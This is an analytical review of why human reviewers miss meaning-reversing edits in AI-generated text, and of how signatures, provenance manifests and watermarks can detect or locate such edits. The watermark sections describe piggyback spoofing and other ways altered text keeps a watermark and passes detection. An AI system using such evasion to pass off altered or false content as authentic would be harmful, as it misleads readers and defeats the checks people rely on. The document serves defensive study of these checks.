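Research on choice blindness gives little reason to expect that reviewers who see a text again after approving it will remember it well enough to notice a change. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has switched the result of one's own choice. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly gave them the one they had not chosen. People detected only 13% of these swaps at the time, and they gave confident reasons for choices they had never made.

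In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI answers. Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same question. Participants selected the better answer in each pair, a task that developers use to train chatbots. After four of the 20 choices, Wu showed them the rejected answer on the next page under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice.

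Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. When asked why people call Lucifer the "morning star", one participant chose an answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer instead, which described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 18 detections came from 11 people, but Wu's confidence interval, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 6 to 14%, treats all 200 swaps as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The 9% also leaves out people who noticed a swap but said nothing, because a swap counted as detected only if the written justification mentioned it. Nine participants who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. But an unreported suspicion doesn't help anyone who relies on a reviewer to stop an altered text.

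Wu's experiment differs from editing a text in ways that could make the change either easier or harder to notice. The swap replaced the whole answer, so there was far more to notice than one missing word. But the participants had read both answers a moment earlier, so the wrong one was already familiar, and nobody had asked them to look for changes. They also couldn't compare the two answers side by side.

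Weak preferences may explain part of the result. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels in only 56.1% of cases, close to chance. Someone who finds two answers about equally good can defend either without much confusion. People notice more changes when they care about the question. Wu cites an earlier survey that secretly reversed people's stated positions on moral and political issues, and they still noticed only 33 to 50% of the reversals. Such a reversal resembles reversed advice more closely than a swap between two chatbot answers does.

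The risk of missing an edit is greatest when a document still carries the reviewer's earlier approval. A manager who sees an altered paragraph marked "approved by you" may defend it instead of asking who changed it.

### Does the reader know enough?

The clearest evidence about reviewers' knowledge comes from a hospital in Wenzhou, China. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave the same 200 reports to four pairs of readers. Half the reports contained errors from routine work, 120 in all. An error counted as clinically significant if it could change the report's meaning and mislead another doctor.

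| Readers | All errors found | Clinically significant errors found | Other errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 81% | 71% | 0% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 79% | 80% | 1% |
| Physicians in other fields | 66% | 69% | 57% | 13% |
| People who were not physicians | 38% | 32% | 53% | 17% |

The bottom row is the most worrying for reversals because readers without medical training found only a third of the errors that changed the meaning. They found about half of the errors that left it intact, many of which they could presumably recognise as bad wording. Physicians outside radiology, by contrast, found a larger share of the errors that changed the meaning than of those that didn't. A lay reader could correct several typos in an AI-written leaflet, reasonably believe the check was thorough, and still miss a reversed instruction.

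One of the two non-physicians found 72% of the location errors, and the other found 24%. The physicians outside radiology found 88%, the same as the junior radiologists, perhaps because noticing a contradiction between "left" and "right" takes little specialist knowledge.

Knowledge of the field also prevented false alarms, because a reader without it can't tell an unusual but correct phrase from a wrong one. But the senior radiologists' 0% false-alarm rate comes from only 100 clean reports, so their actual rate could be as high as about 3%.

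Even the radiologists missed about one error in five, and the true rate may be higher. Zhou and colleagues collected reports that someone had later modified, so a colleague had already noticed most of the errors, and the sample would tend to leave out errors that nobody ever noticed.

Ben Abacha and colleagues cite a survey in which one in five patients who read a clinical note reported a mistake, and 40% of those patients considered it serious. Patients know their own history better than any reviewer does, so they can spot an operation they never had, but that knowledge doesn't help them notice a reversed warning about a drug they have just heard of. The survey can't be used to calculate the share of mistakes patients caught, because nobody knows how many the notes contained.

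### Attention and time

Ignorance can't explain the Moses illusion. Inattention has strong experimental support as an explanation because psychologists have varied attention directly. Bohan found that people caught fewer wrong words under a heavier mental load. The instructions people received also changed the detection rate. Several of the experiments included a questionnaire to check what participants knew, which helps separate people who missed an error from people who couldn't have recognised it.

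Instructions may also account for much of the gap between the medical studies. The radiologists had to find errors, while Biro's physicians had to answer patients and check for errors as part of that job. Thinking about how to reassure a worried parent leaves less attention for the name of a drug. But the errors also differed, so comparing these studies can't show how much the instructions contributed.

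Reviewers seem to do worse on long or complex texts. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' test, the most experienced radiologist scored 72% on X-ray reports and 62% on MRI reports, which tend to be longer. The least experienced scored 52% and 35%. All three radiologists spent more than twice as long on each MRI report, but the extra time didn't make up for the difficulty. Length may not be the only reason, since MRI reports also use different vocabulary.

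Time pressure is a plausible explanation, but none of these studies tested it by giving some readers less time than others. In the 2024 radiology experiment, residents took an average of 66.6 seconds per report and attending physicians took 43.2, but both groups found 80% of the errors. In Kunming, the fastest of the three radiologists was also the most accurate. The faster readers had more experience in both cases, which could hide any benefit of taking longer.

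Careful checking would be a lot of work. The Kunming radiologists needed about a minute per report to proofread the text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average. At that speed, proofreading would take over an hour and a half a day, not counting time spent looking at images.

### Trust in the AI

In the survey afterwards, 90% of Biro's physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use, although only one of the 20 had caught every error. Medical Economics reports several explanations from the study, including that the physicians showed automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine, and that the 14 sound drafts may have made them less watchful.

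These suggestions are reasonable, but the experiment couldn't test them. A physician who trusted the drafts and missed the errors may have missed them for some other reason, and then trusted the drafts because nothing seemed wrong. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to give two groups the same drafts and tell one group that a colleague had written them.

The radiology studies show that reviewers can miss errors even when trust in AI isn't a factor. Those readers missed many of the errors in reports written by other radiologists, though trust in a colleague could have a similar effect. In Wu's experiment, people accepted a web page's statement about their own choice, which has little to do with whether they trusted the AI that wrote the answers.

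Ben Abacha and colleagues describe a 2024 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which doctors' replies to patients were more similar to an AI's drafts when the doctors had those drafts to work from. The doctors may have adopted the model's assessment of the case along with its wording. A small number of the drafts could have led to severe harm or death if sent unedited.

In an editorial on the 2024 radiology experiment, Howard Forman asked whether radiologists would proofread less carefully if they knew a model had already found most of the mistakes. Neither the editorial nor the experiment answers that question.

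Outside experiments, clinicians leave many drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the activity logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system. They used 19.4% of the drafts overall, and better prompts raised the share from 12% to 20%. The low share is weaker evidence of distrust than it seems, because the system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply.

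The logs also don't show how carefully clinicians read the drafts they used. If they discard drafts that look wrong, they will still usually send a fluent reply with one reversed instruction, because it looks right.

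## Can signatures and watermarks show where an output was edited?

A developer can mark a text when the model writes it, so that a later check doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing a wrong word. A digital signature reliably shows that someone has changed the text, but not where. Ordinary watermarks survive small edits, so they don't expose a reversal. Some experimental watermarks can locate edits, but the most accurate one makes the text noticeably worse.

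### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. Changing one character of the text changes about half of those bits. No published method makes it practical to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

A hash alone doesn't prevent tampering, because whoever edits the text can compute a new one. The developer therefore signs the hash with a private key that nobody else has:

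signature = Sign(private key, H(x)),

where x is the text and H is the hash function. A reader who receives a text x′ computes H(x′) and uses the developer's public key to test whether it matches the signature. If someone has deleted "not" from the warning about ibuprofen, the test fails. For edits made after signing, the hit rate is effectively 100%.

The test also fails after a harmless change. If an email program replaces straight quotation marks with curly ones, the hash changes as much as it would after a reversal. A failed test also doesn't show what changed, so the checker needs the original to find out. A developer could instead sign each sentence separately, together with its position and the number of sentences in the reply. A failed signature would then point to one sentence.

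Another way to reduce false alarms is to normalise the text before hashing it, for example by removing extra spaces. The check then ignores any edit that normalising removes. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces every run of spaces and line breaks to a single space. This is harmless in a letter, but in Python code, indentation determines which lines belong to an `if` statement, so the same rule could hide an edit that makes a program approve every payment.

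A signature cannot detect a reversal that the model wrote itself. If the model drops a "not" while summarising a leaflet, the developer signs the wrong advice, and every later test confirms that it is genuine. That result can still be useful in a dispute like Air Canada's, because it shows that the company's own system gave the wrong answer and that nobody altered it on the way to the customer.

### Signed provenance for text

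The best-known standard for signed content comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its *Content Credentials* (2026) describes how to attach a manifest, a signed record of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed. An image file can hold a manifest, but plain text has no obvious place for one.

Version 2.4 of the standard defines three ways to embed a manifest in text, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. A web page can include the manifest in its HTML or link to it there. Structured text, such as source code, can hold it in a comment. For ordinary prose, a program encodes the manifest as a string of invisible characters called variation selectors. Unicode, the international standard for characters, has 256 of them, one for each possible byte.

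The invisible characters stay with the text when someone copies and pastes all of it. But a program that strips invisible characters, as Feng and colleagues' normaliser does, would probably delete the manifest. A person who copies only one sentence may leave the manifest behind, or copy it with text that no longer matches the signature. The standard recommends this method only where no other is feasible, according to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for a software library. *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* (Constable and Hadley, January 2026) raised the practice for discussion by Unicode's technical committee without recommending a response.

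C2PA also allows manifests to be kept in a separate repository, which suits formats such as text. The reader then has to find the right manifest for a text that may have changed. The standard doesn't require chatbot developers to sign anything, so a missing manifest is evidence of tampering only if the developer is known to sign every answer.

### Why ordinary watermarks survive a reversal

A watermark is part of the wording itself, so it remains even if someone retypes the text. *BiMark* (2025) describes the green-list method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. A program uses a secret key to divide the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes green tokens more likely. In many versions, it draws a new green list for each token, based on the token before. If l_u is the model's score for token u, G is the green list and δ is the strength of the watermark,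 the new probability of u is

p(u) = exp(l_u + δ·1[u ∈ G]) / Σ_v exp(l_v + δ·1[v ∈ G]),

where 1[u ∈ G] is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the model considers "drug" and "medicine" equally likely, rules out all other words, and only "drug" is green. With δ = 2, the probability of "drug" rises from 50% to 88%.

Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, an unwatermarked text of T tokens should contain about T/2 of them. For a text with g green tokens, the detector calculates

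z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4).

A 200-token reply with 150 green tokens has a z-score of 7.1. Deleting "not" removes at most one green token, and it can turn the next token red because the token before it has changed. That leaves at least 148 green tokens out of 199 and a z-score of at least 6.9. With a typical cutoff of 4, the detector still attributes the reversed advice to the model.

Developers design watermarks to survive edits because users could otherwise remove them by changing a few words. This robustness also lets an attacker change a text's meaning while keeping its watermark, a technique called piggyback spoofing. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 make texts wrong or reverse their meaning by changing fewer than three words in each, and 94% of the edited texts still passed as watermarked.

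*Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer example. A model had praised a person, K.G., as a "problem-solver" with "outstanding character". An attacker edited the text to call K.G. a "troublemaker" with "questionable character", but the share of green words fell only from 0.95 to 0.85. When the attacker changed only the second half of the text, the share fell to 0.92.

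At least one of these watermarks is in wide use. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, reports that Anthropic says Claude models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. By 8 November, Anthropic also listed two older models as marked. SynthID-Text selects tokens through a tournament among candidates that depends on a secret key, instead of adding a fixed amount to the scores of green tokens.

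Feng and colleagues tested whether the strength of the SynthID-Text watermark could separate altered texts from intact ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this test flagged only 3.3 to 13.0% of the altered texts. They used small open models, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed its settings, so the figures for Claude may differ.

Outsiders can't easily run such a test on Claude. Desyatirikov had no access to Anthropic's detection service, and a published method for finding watermarks without a key found none in ten configurations on a Claude model that Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned test found a pattern, but the result was inconclusive because the model refused many of the prompts. A reader who suspects someone has edited a Claude answer would therefore need Anthropic's help to test the watermark.

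### Tying the watermark to the meaning

Liu and colleagues propose a watermark that should disappear when the meaning changes. It works like this:

1. The model writes an answer without a watermark.
2. A second model, the mapping model, reads the whole answer and chooses a green list based on its meaning.
3. The first model paraphrases the answer, favouring words on the green list.
4. To test a suspect text, a checker gives that text to the mapping model and counts how many of its words are on the resulting list.

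A faithful paraphrase should produce nearly the same list of green words as the original, so its share of green words stays high. But an edit that changes the meaning should produce a different list, leaving the text with a share of green words no higher than any other text would have on that list.

The mapping model learns this from sets of three texts: an original x, a faithful paraphrase x⁺ and an altered version x⁻. This is called contrastive training, and its loss is

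loss = max(0, sim(f(x), f(x⁻)) − sim(f(x), f(x⁺)) + α),

where f is the mapping model, sim is cosine similarity and α is a margin. The loss reaches zero only when the paraphrase is closer to the original than the altered version is, by at least α. Ordinary embedding models often get this order wrong.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the usual green-list watermark still separated texts with reversed sentiment from unwatermarked ones with an AUC of 0.99. With the new watermark, the AUC was 0.35 for news texts and 0.29 for answers to questions. Values below 0.5 mean the altered texts usually had fewer green words than texts that never had a watermark. The new watermark still worked well on unaltered texts, with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, but this fell to between 0.72 and 0.81 after a faithful paraphrase. In an example from Liu and colleagues, altering a text about farmers' markets lowered its share of green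 words from 0.72 to 0.40.

The contrastive training made the watermark sensitive to the edits. With a mapping model trained only to classify sentiment, the AUC for altered texts was 0.93 to 0.97, so the watermark almost always survived.

Several of the same researchers later improved the mapping model with reinforcement learning. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded the model when the watermark survived a paraphrase and disappeared after a harmful edit. For news texts, this raised the AUC after paraphrasing from 0.72 to 0.95, while the AUC after sentiment was reversed changed little, from 0.35 to 0.32. Without an extra penalty, the mapping model learned to recognise the style of altered texts even when they had never contained a watermark. Developers also have to retrain the mapping model for each language model.

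This is indirect evidence about one-word reversals. The sentiment edits usually changed several words, and the mapping model began as a sentiment classifier for tweets. "Take this with food" and "Do not take this with food" are both neutral in tone, so the model might give them similar lists. The extra paraphrase is also a risk because Kaliutau found possible shifts in meaning in most of the rewrites he reviewed.

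*DualGuard* (2025) also objects that this watermark doesn't identify tampering. An altered answer looks like text without a watermark. This protects the developer from blame for words its model didn't write, but a reader can't tell whether someone altered the answer or wrote it from scratch.

### Combining a robust and a fragile watermark

Feng and colleagues address this objection by putting two watermarks in the same text. The green lists of the robust watermark depend on only the previous token, while those of the fragile one depend on everything written so far. If someone deletes a "not", the robust watermark changes only around the deletion, but the fragile one breaks for the rest of the text. The detector computes a z-score for each and reaches one of three verdicts:

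| Robust score | Fragile score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Intact |
| High | Low | Tampered |
| Low | Either | No watermark |

An attacker changed nine of the 200 words in an article about tiki bars, and one of the edits turned "tiki is not dead" into "tiki is dead". The robust score fell only slightly, from 11.29 to 10.63, but the fragile score fell from 9.63 to −0.78.

Across all tests, the method flagged 89.5 to 100% of altered texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while none of the four ordinary watermarks flagged more than 23.1%. The method's text was also about as natural as text with the ordinary watermarks, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the wording a lower probability.

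However, the lightest random edits replaced 5% of the tokens, which is 15 tokens in a 300-token text. A single deletion late in the text would be harder to detect. If the fragile evidence in the tiki article is spread evenly, deleting one word three quarters of the way through would leave three quarters of that evidence intact. The score would fall only from 9.63 to about 7.2, so the text might still pass as unedited. The same deletion a tenth of the way through would lower the score to about 1.

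Feng and colleagues acknowledge that edits near the end of a text affect little of the fragile watermark, and suggest scoring the last parts separately. The point where the watermark breaks could in principle show where the first edit is, but they tested only verdicts on whole texts. Correcting a typo also breaks the watermark, so a "tampered" verdict doesn't mean the advice has been reversed.

*Bileve* (2024) describes an earlier attempt to hide a cryptographic signature in the choice of words. When Feng and colleagues tested it, the signature failed on 91.1% of unmodified texts. It covered the exact tokens the model had produced, and splitting the finished text into tokens again often gave a slightly different sequence.

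### Combinatorial watermarking

*Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (Xie, Siddeek and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark designed to locate edits. In the simplest version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two sets, and the model alternates between them from one token to the next. The formula is the same as for a green list, except that the favoured set depends on a token's position instead of the token before it. With a very large δ, the model always follows the pattern. With a smaller δ, the model sometimes breaks the pattern to use a more natural word.

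To look for edits, a program slides a window of w tokens along the text. Let I(t) be 1 if the window starting at token t fits the pattern and 0 if it doesn't. For w = 2, a window fits if its two tokens come from different sets. The local statistic for token t is the average over the w windows that contain it:

E(t) = (1/w) Σ I(t − i), for i = 0 to w − 1.

The program flags a token if E(t) falls below a threshold τ.

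#### A sequence worked by hand

Take the warning "The patient should not take ibuprofen with this medicine". Treat each word as one token, and suppose that the words alternate perfectly, starting with "The" in A, so that "not" is in B. Deleting "not" gives this sequence:

| Word | Set | Does the window with the next word fit? | E(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | A | Yes | – |
| patient | B | Yes | 1 |
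| should | A | No | 0.5 |
| take | A | Yes | 0.5 |
| ibuprofen | B | Yes | 1 |
| with | A | Yes | 1 |
| this | B | Yes | 1 |
| medicine | A | – | – |

The dashes mark positions without a full set of windows. The two A words now next to each other show where the gap is, and a threshold between 0.5 and 1 flags both. Deleting any single word from the middle of a strict alternation has this effect, because the words on either side of it always come from the same set. Inserting a single word from either set also breaks the pattern.

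A swap is less certain to show up. For example, changing "not" to "now" also reverses the advice. If "now" is in A, there are three A words in a row, and E(t) for "now" is 0. If "now" is in B, the pattern stays intact and the edit doesn't show. With sets of equal size, a random replacement has about a 50% chance of going unnoticed.

Deleting two neighbouring words also leaves the alternation intact. This is a serious gap because many warnings use "do not". For example, "If you are unsure, do not restart the server" becomes "If you are unsure, restart the server". Xie and colleagues confirmed that the A/B pattern is poor at detecting deletions of two, four or six tokens. Their longer pattern, which repeats A, C, A, D, B, C, B, D, detected them much better.

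#### The false-alarm bound

If the model always follows the pattern, an unedited text never triggers an alarm. If it sometimes breaks the pattern, let μ be the probability that a window in an unedited text fits. For any threshold τ below μ, Xie and colleagues prove that

Pr(E(t) < τ | no edit) ≤ exp(−w²(μ − τ)² / (2Δ)),

where Δ is the sum, over all pairs of windows containing token t, of the probability that both windows fit. The bound improves as the gap between μ and τ grows, because a lower threshold tolerates more natural breaks in the pattern.

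The bound on the false-alarm rate is never below about 61%, so it guarantees little in practice. The exponent can't fall below −1/2 because Δ, the average of the squared number of fitting windows, is at least the square of their average number, w²μ². The actual false-alarm rate can be far lower, but researchers have to measure it on unedited text. Xie and colleagues describe the bound as relatively loose and set their thresholds by experiment.

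#### The misinformation test

For their most realistic test, Xie and colleagues generated 139 texts of 100 tokens each with the A/B watermark. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash insert clear misinformation into each one by changing at most six words. A person checked 50 of the results and found that 90% did contain clear misinformation. The detector located the edits at these rates:

| Tokens edited | Number of texts | Detection accuracy |
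|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 81.4% |
| 2 | 44 | 90.9% |
| 3 to 9 | 36 | 91.7% |

The edits in the first row are close to one-word reversals, although many of them probably changed a name or date instead of reversing a claim. With 59 texts, the true detection rate could be from about 70 to 89%. The measured rate is higher than the A/B pattern alone would predict if most of the edits were swaps, since about half of swaps should be invisible. Some edits may have been insertions or deletions, and chance alarms may also have raised the rate.

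Xie and colleagues counted a detection as correct if it was within three tokens of the edit, so a chance alarm nearby could count as a correct detection. They set their thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per position, and a position counted as a false alarm if the detector flagged anything within three tokens of it. An unedited 200-token reply would have about 20 such positions, or roughly three separate alarms, since one isolated alarm affects seven positions. Most unedited replies of that length would contain at least one alarm, so the method is better suited to showing a reviewer where to look than to deciding whether anyone has edited a text.

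The models were also old and small. The misinformation test used OPT-2.7B, and the other experiments used OPT-1.3B and Llama 2 7B, all released in 2022 or 2023. A stronger watermark located edits better but raised perplexity, and the longer pattern raised it most. One likely reason is that dividing the vocabulary into four sets leaves the model fewer suitable words at each position. Xie and colleagues say their method is less effective for edits of one or two tokens, which include most reversals.

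### Error-correcting codes

Some of the same researchers retested the A/B pattern on Qwen3-8B, a newer model, in *Anchor-ECC* (Deng, Siddeek and colleagues, 2026). They divided each answer into blocks of eight tokens and made random edits. Even with a very strong watermark, the A/B detector caught only 38.6% of the edited blocks and wrongly flagged 10.9% of the unedited ones.

Much of the drop probably comes from a stricter rule that flagged a token only if none of its windows fit. In the worked example, deleting "not" leaves "should" and "take" with one fitting window each, so this rule misses the deletion. The longer pattern caught 82.9% of edited blocks, with a false-alarm rate of 13.8%.

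Deng and colleagues replaced the repeating pattern with an error-correcting code, a technique for detecting damage to transmitted data. Each block has seven ordinary tokens, which stand for 0 or 1 depending on their set, followed by an "anchor" token that marks the end of the block. One of the code's rules is that the sum of the positions of the 1s must leave the same remainder in every block when divided by eight. Swapping a token for one in the other set changes the sum by between 1 and 7, so the remainder changes. Insertions and deletions also shift the anchor.

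With the strongest watermark, this code caught 99.7% of edited blocks. In unedited answers, it falsely flagged an average of about 1.3 of the 18 blocks on Qwen3-8B, but only 0.07 on Mistral 7B, or about one block in every 14 answers.

The 99.7% figure depends on how the researchers made the edits, because every random swap moved a token to the other set. When a language model made the edits, about 9% of the edited blocks kept the same pattern of sets, and the detector missed those changes. It flagged 90.4% of blocks with malicious edits, such as a distorted claim or a changed stance, and 93.4% of blocks with benign edits, such as better grammar. An alarm therefore directs a reviewer to a short passage but doesn't indicate whether the edit reversed the meaning.

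This accuracy also comes with a large loss of text quality. The strongest watermark raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity from 1.96 to 67.0, or to 30.1 with a larger choice of anchor words. A weaker watermark gave a perplexity of 32.3 but detected only 52.2% of edited blocks, with a false-alarm rate of 21.1%.

A strong watermark can also change the meaning of an output. When asked why marathon runners tend to have small frames, the model mentioned the demands of their sports with a weak watermark, but attributed their build to "competitive modesty" with the strongest one. In a medical answer, a watermark that strong could introduce the kind of error it is supposed to help reviewers find.

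## How should a review be arranged to catch reversals?

Every check described so far misses some reversals or flags many sound texts, so a careful review has to combine several. Answering the same questions from the source and from the output, then comparing the answers, has the best trial evidence. The evidence for double reading is weak, and the support for difference displays, checklists and readback is mostly reasoning.

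### Most alarms will be false

Suppose a company produces 10,000 outputs and 10 of them contain a reversal. A check with a 90% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate finds 9 of the 10, but it also flags about 200 of the 9,990 sound outputs. Only 9 of its 209 alarms, or about 4%, are genuine. In general,

share of alarms that are genuine = hp / (hp + f(1 − p)),

where p is the share of outputs with a reversal, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Raising the hit rate to 100% would increase the genuine share only to 4.8%. Halving the false-alarm rate would almost double it, to 8.3%.

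Such a check is still worth running before a person reads anything. The reviewer then has 209 texts to examine instead of 10,000, which at five minutes each takes about 17 hours rather than 833. One in 23 of those texts contains a reversal, compared with one in 1,000 in the whole collection. However, the reviewer never sees the one reversal that the check missed.

### Similar checks miss the same errors

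A second check can catch some of the reversals the first one misses. If two checks each miss 35% of reversals, their misses are independent, and an alarm from either one stops the output, about 12% of reversals (0.35 × 0.35) get through. Stopping an output on either alarm also nearly doubles the false alarms. If the company acts only when both checks raise an alarm, it catches just 42% of reversals.

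Two checks often miss the same texts, though. If m is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share that gets past both is m² + ρm(1 − m). For m = 35%, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Reversals that both checks miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 12% |
| 0.21 | 17% |
| 0.56 | 25% |
| 1 (identical) | 35% |

The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two answers. The errors of ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21. By the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), ten such judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same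 error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations among models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference on their main test (0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models). The correlation between leading models and small open models was only 0.07, so a weaker second checker may add more than another strong one. Weak judges can make a majority vote less accurate, but a company looking for reversals doesn't need a vote and can investigate an alarm from any checker.

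In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran 11 AI review set-ups on them. Using different checkers helped a lot, since the best set-up caught 71 errors and all 11 together caught 93, while running the same model again found nothing new. But the set-ups tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, there would have been less than a 2% chance of even one error escaping all 11, yet seven did, all of them deletions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which could be numerous, since the best set-up made 512 comments on the ten papers.

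Telling a judge what to look for doesn't necessarily make its errors differ from another judge's. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised grading models. Even when their instructions mentioned scope and negation, the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

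A developer can also ask one model about a claim and its negation separately. If the model accepts both "The leaflet allows ibuprofen" and "The leaflet forbids ibuprofen", it must be wrong about one. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that consistent errors leave no contradiction to find. A model that has misread the leaflet can accept the false claim and reject the true one, and another model may make the same mistake.

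### People miss rare errors more often

Human reviewers also have trouble when nearly every text is sound. People searching images for an object miss it more often when it is rarely present, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

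People seem to become more reluctant to report a target, rather than less able to see one. Signal detection theory separates the two by measuring ability as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 2.56. If the same reviewer becomes more cautious and the false-alarm rate drops to 1%, the hit rate falls to about 59%, with no change in ability.

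*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more cautious about reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't change significantly. Radiologists and airport security officers showed no reliable difference from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be too high. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes one experiment that found no prevalence effect, perhaps because the task was easy.

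Feedback after every image made the shift larger, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. A company that tells reviewers "correct, no error" after each error-free text could have the same problem. Inattention may matter too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to people's attention drifting from the task.

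All of this evidence is about images. A "not" missing from a sentence isn't visible the way a gun in a suitcase is, so the size of the effect could be quite different in proofreading. But a reviewer who has approved 999 sound texts has the same reason to expect the next one to be fine.

### Planted reversals keep reviewers alert and measure them

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how airports use a program to add pictures of bombs, guns or knives to X-ray images of real luggage. These fake threats make targets more common and give screeners feedback on their performance. A company could plant reversals in AI-generated text in the same way, as long as a program tracks them and removes them before any text reaches a customer.

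There is good laboratory evidence that adding extra targets to a search helps people find the ones already there. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Mixing in extra displays that contained a T raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays without a significant rise in false alarms. In a harder version with two target letters, the average hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

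When students searched for both T and O but the planted displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. If proofreading works the same way, planting wrong doses won't help reviewers notice a missing "not". The planted errors should therefore include deleted negations, antonyms, changed units and exceptions in which "unless" has become "if".

Planted targets haven't clearly outperformed a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two people searching the same images with one person searching half as many, plus enough planted targets to keep the workload equal. With planted targets, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and they told targets from non-targets about equally well under both arrangements. The participants were young adults looking at letters and simulated tumours, not radiologists.

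Reversals are so rare that planting enough of them throughout the work would take a lot of work. In the example of 10,000 outputs, a company would have to add about 1,100 reversals to raise their share to 10%. If reviewers read only the 209 texts that a program has flagged, adding about 13 would reach the same share.

Planted errors also show a checker's hit rate, which can't be measured on ordinary work because nobody knows what the checker missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker for research papers that found 60.0% of 90 planted mistakes, and 55.9% of those in running text. Researchers also examined 316 of its alarms on unaltered papers and confirmed 83.2% of them. A company needs to measure both the hit rate and the share of alarms that are genuine. It also needs a reasonably large sample, because a reviewer who catches 90 of 100 planted reversals could have a true hit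 rate anywhere from about 82% to 95%.

The size of the planted errors also matters, because a company that plants only glaring reversals will overestimate how often its reviewers catch subtle ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos and caught 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off, but 55% of those that were four points off. Across all sizes, they caught 44% of the planted ratings and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ones.

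### Showing what changed

When the original is available, an ordinary comparison program finds every changed word, including deletions, so the reviewer only has to decide which changes matter. The program could list changes to negations, numbers, units, exceptions and obligations first, so that the reviewer sees likely reversals before minor corrections such as punctuation.

The argument for such a display is mainly logical, but it has some indirect support, since GPT-4 did better on SummEdits when it also had the original summary. However, a language model is a poor substitute for the comparison program. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when given both versions.

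### A checklist of risky words

A checklist can direct attention to the words whose change or omission most often reverses the meaning, such as "not", "unless", "except", "above", "below", "must", "may" and units like "mg". But checking only the finished text against the list can't reveal a word that was dropped. It is better to list the risky words in the source and have the reviewer find what became of each one in the output. For "do not take with ibuprofen", the reviewer would look for a prohibition, which might be worded with "avoid" instead of "not".

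The evidence on AI judges is discouraging. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes five kinds of remedy for judges that overlook omissions in clinical notes, including changes to what they check, more votes and automatically rewritten prompts. None made the judges reliable enough to decide whether an individual note had an omission. The checklist in Asgari and colleagues' test raised both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

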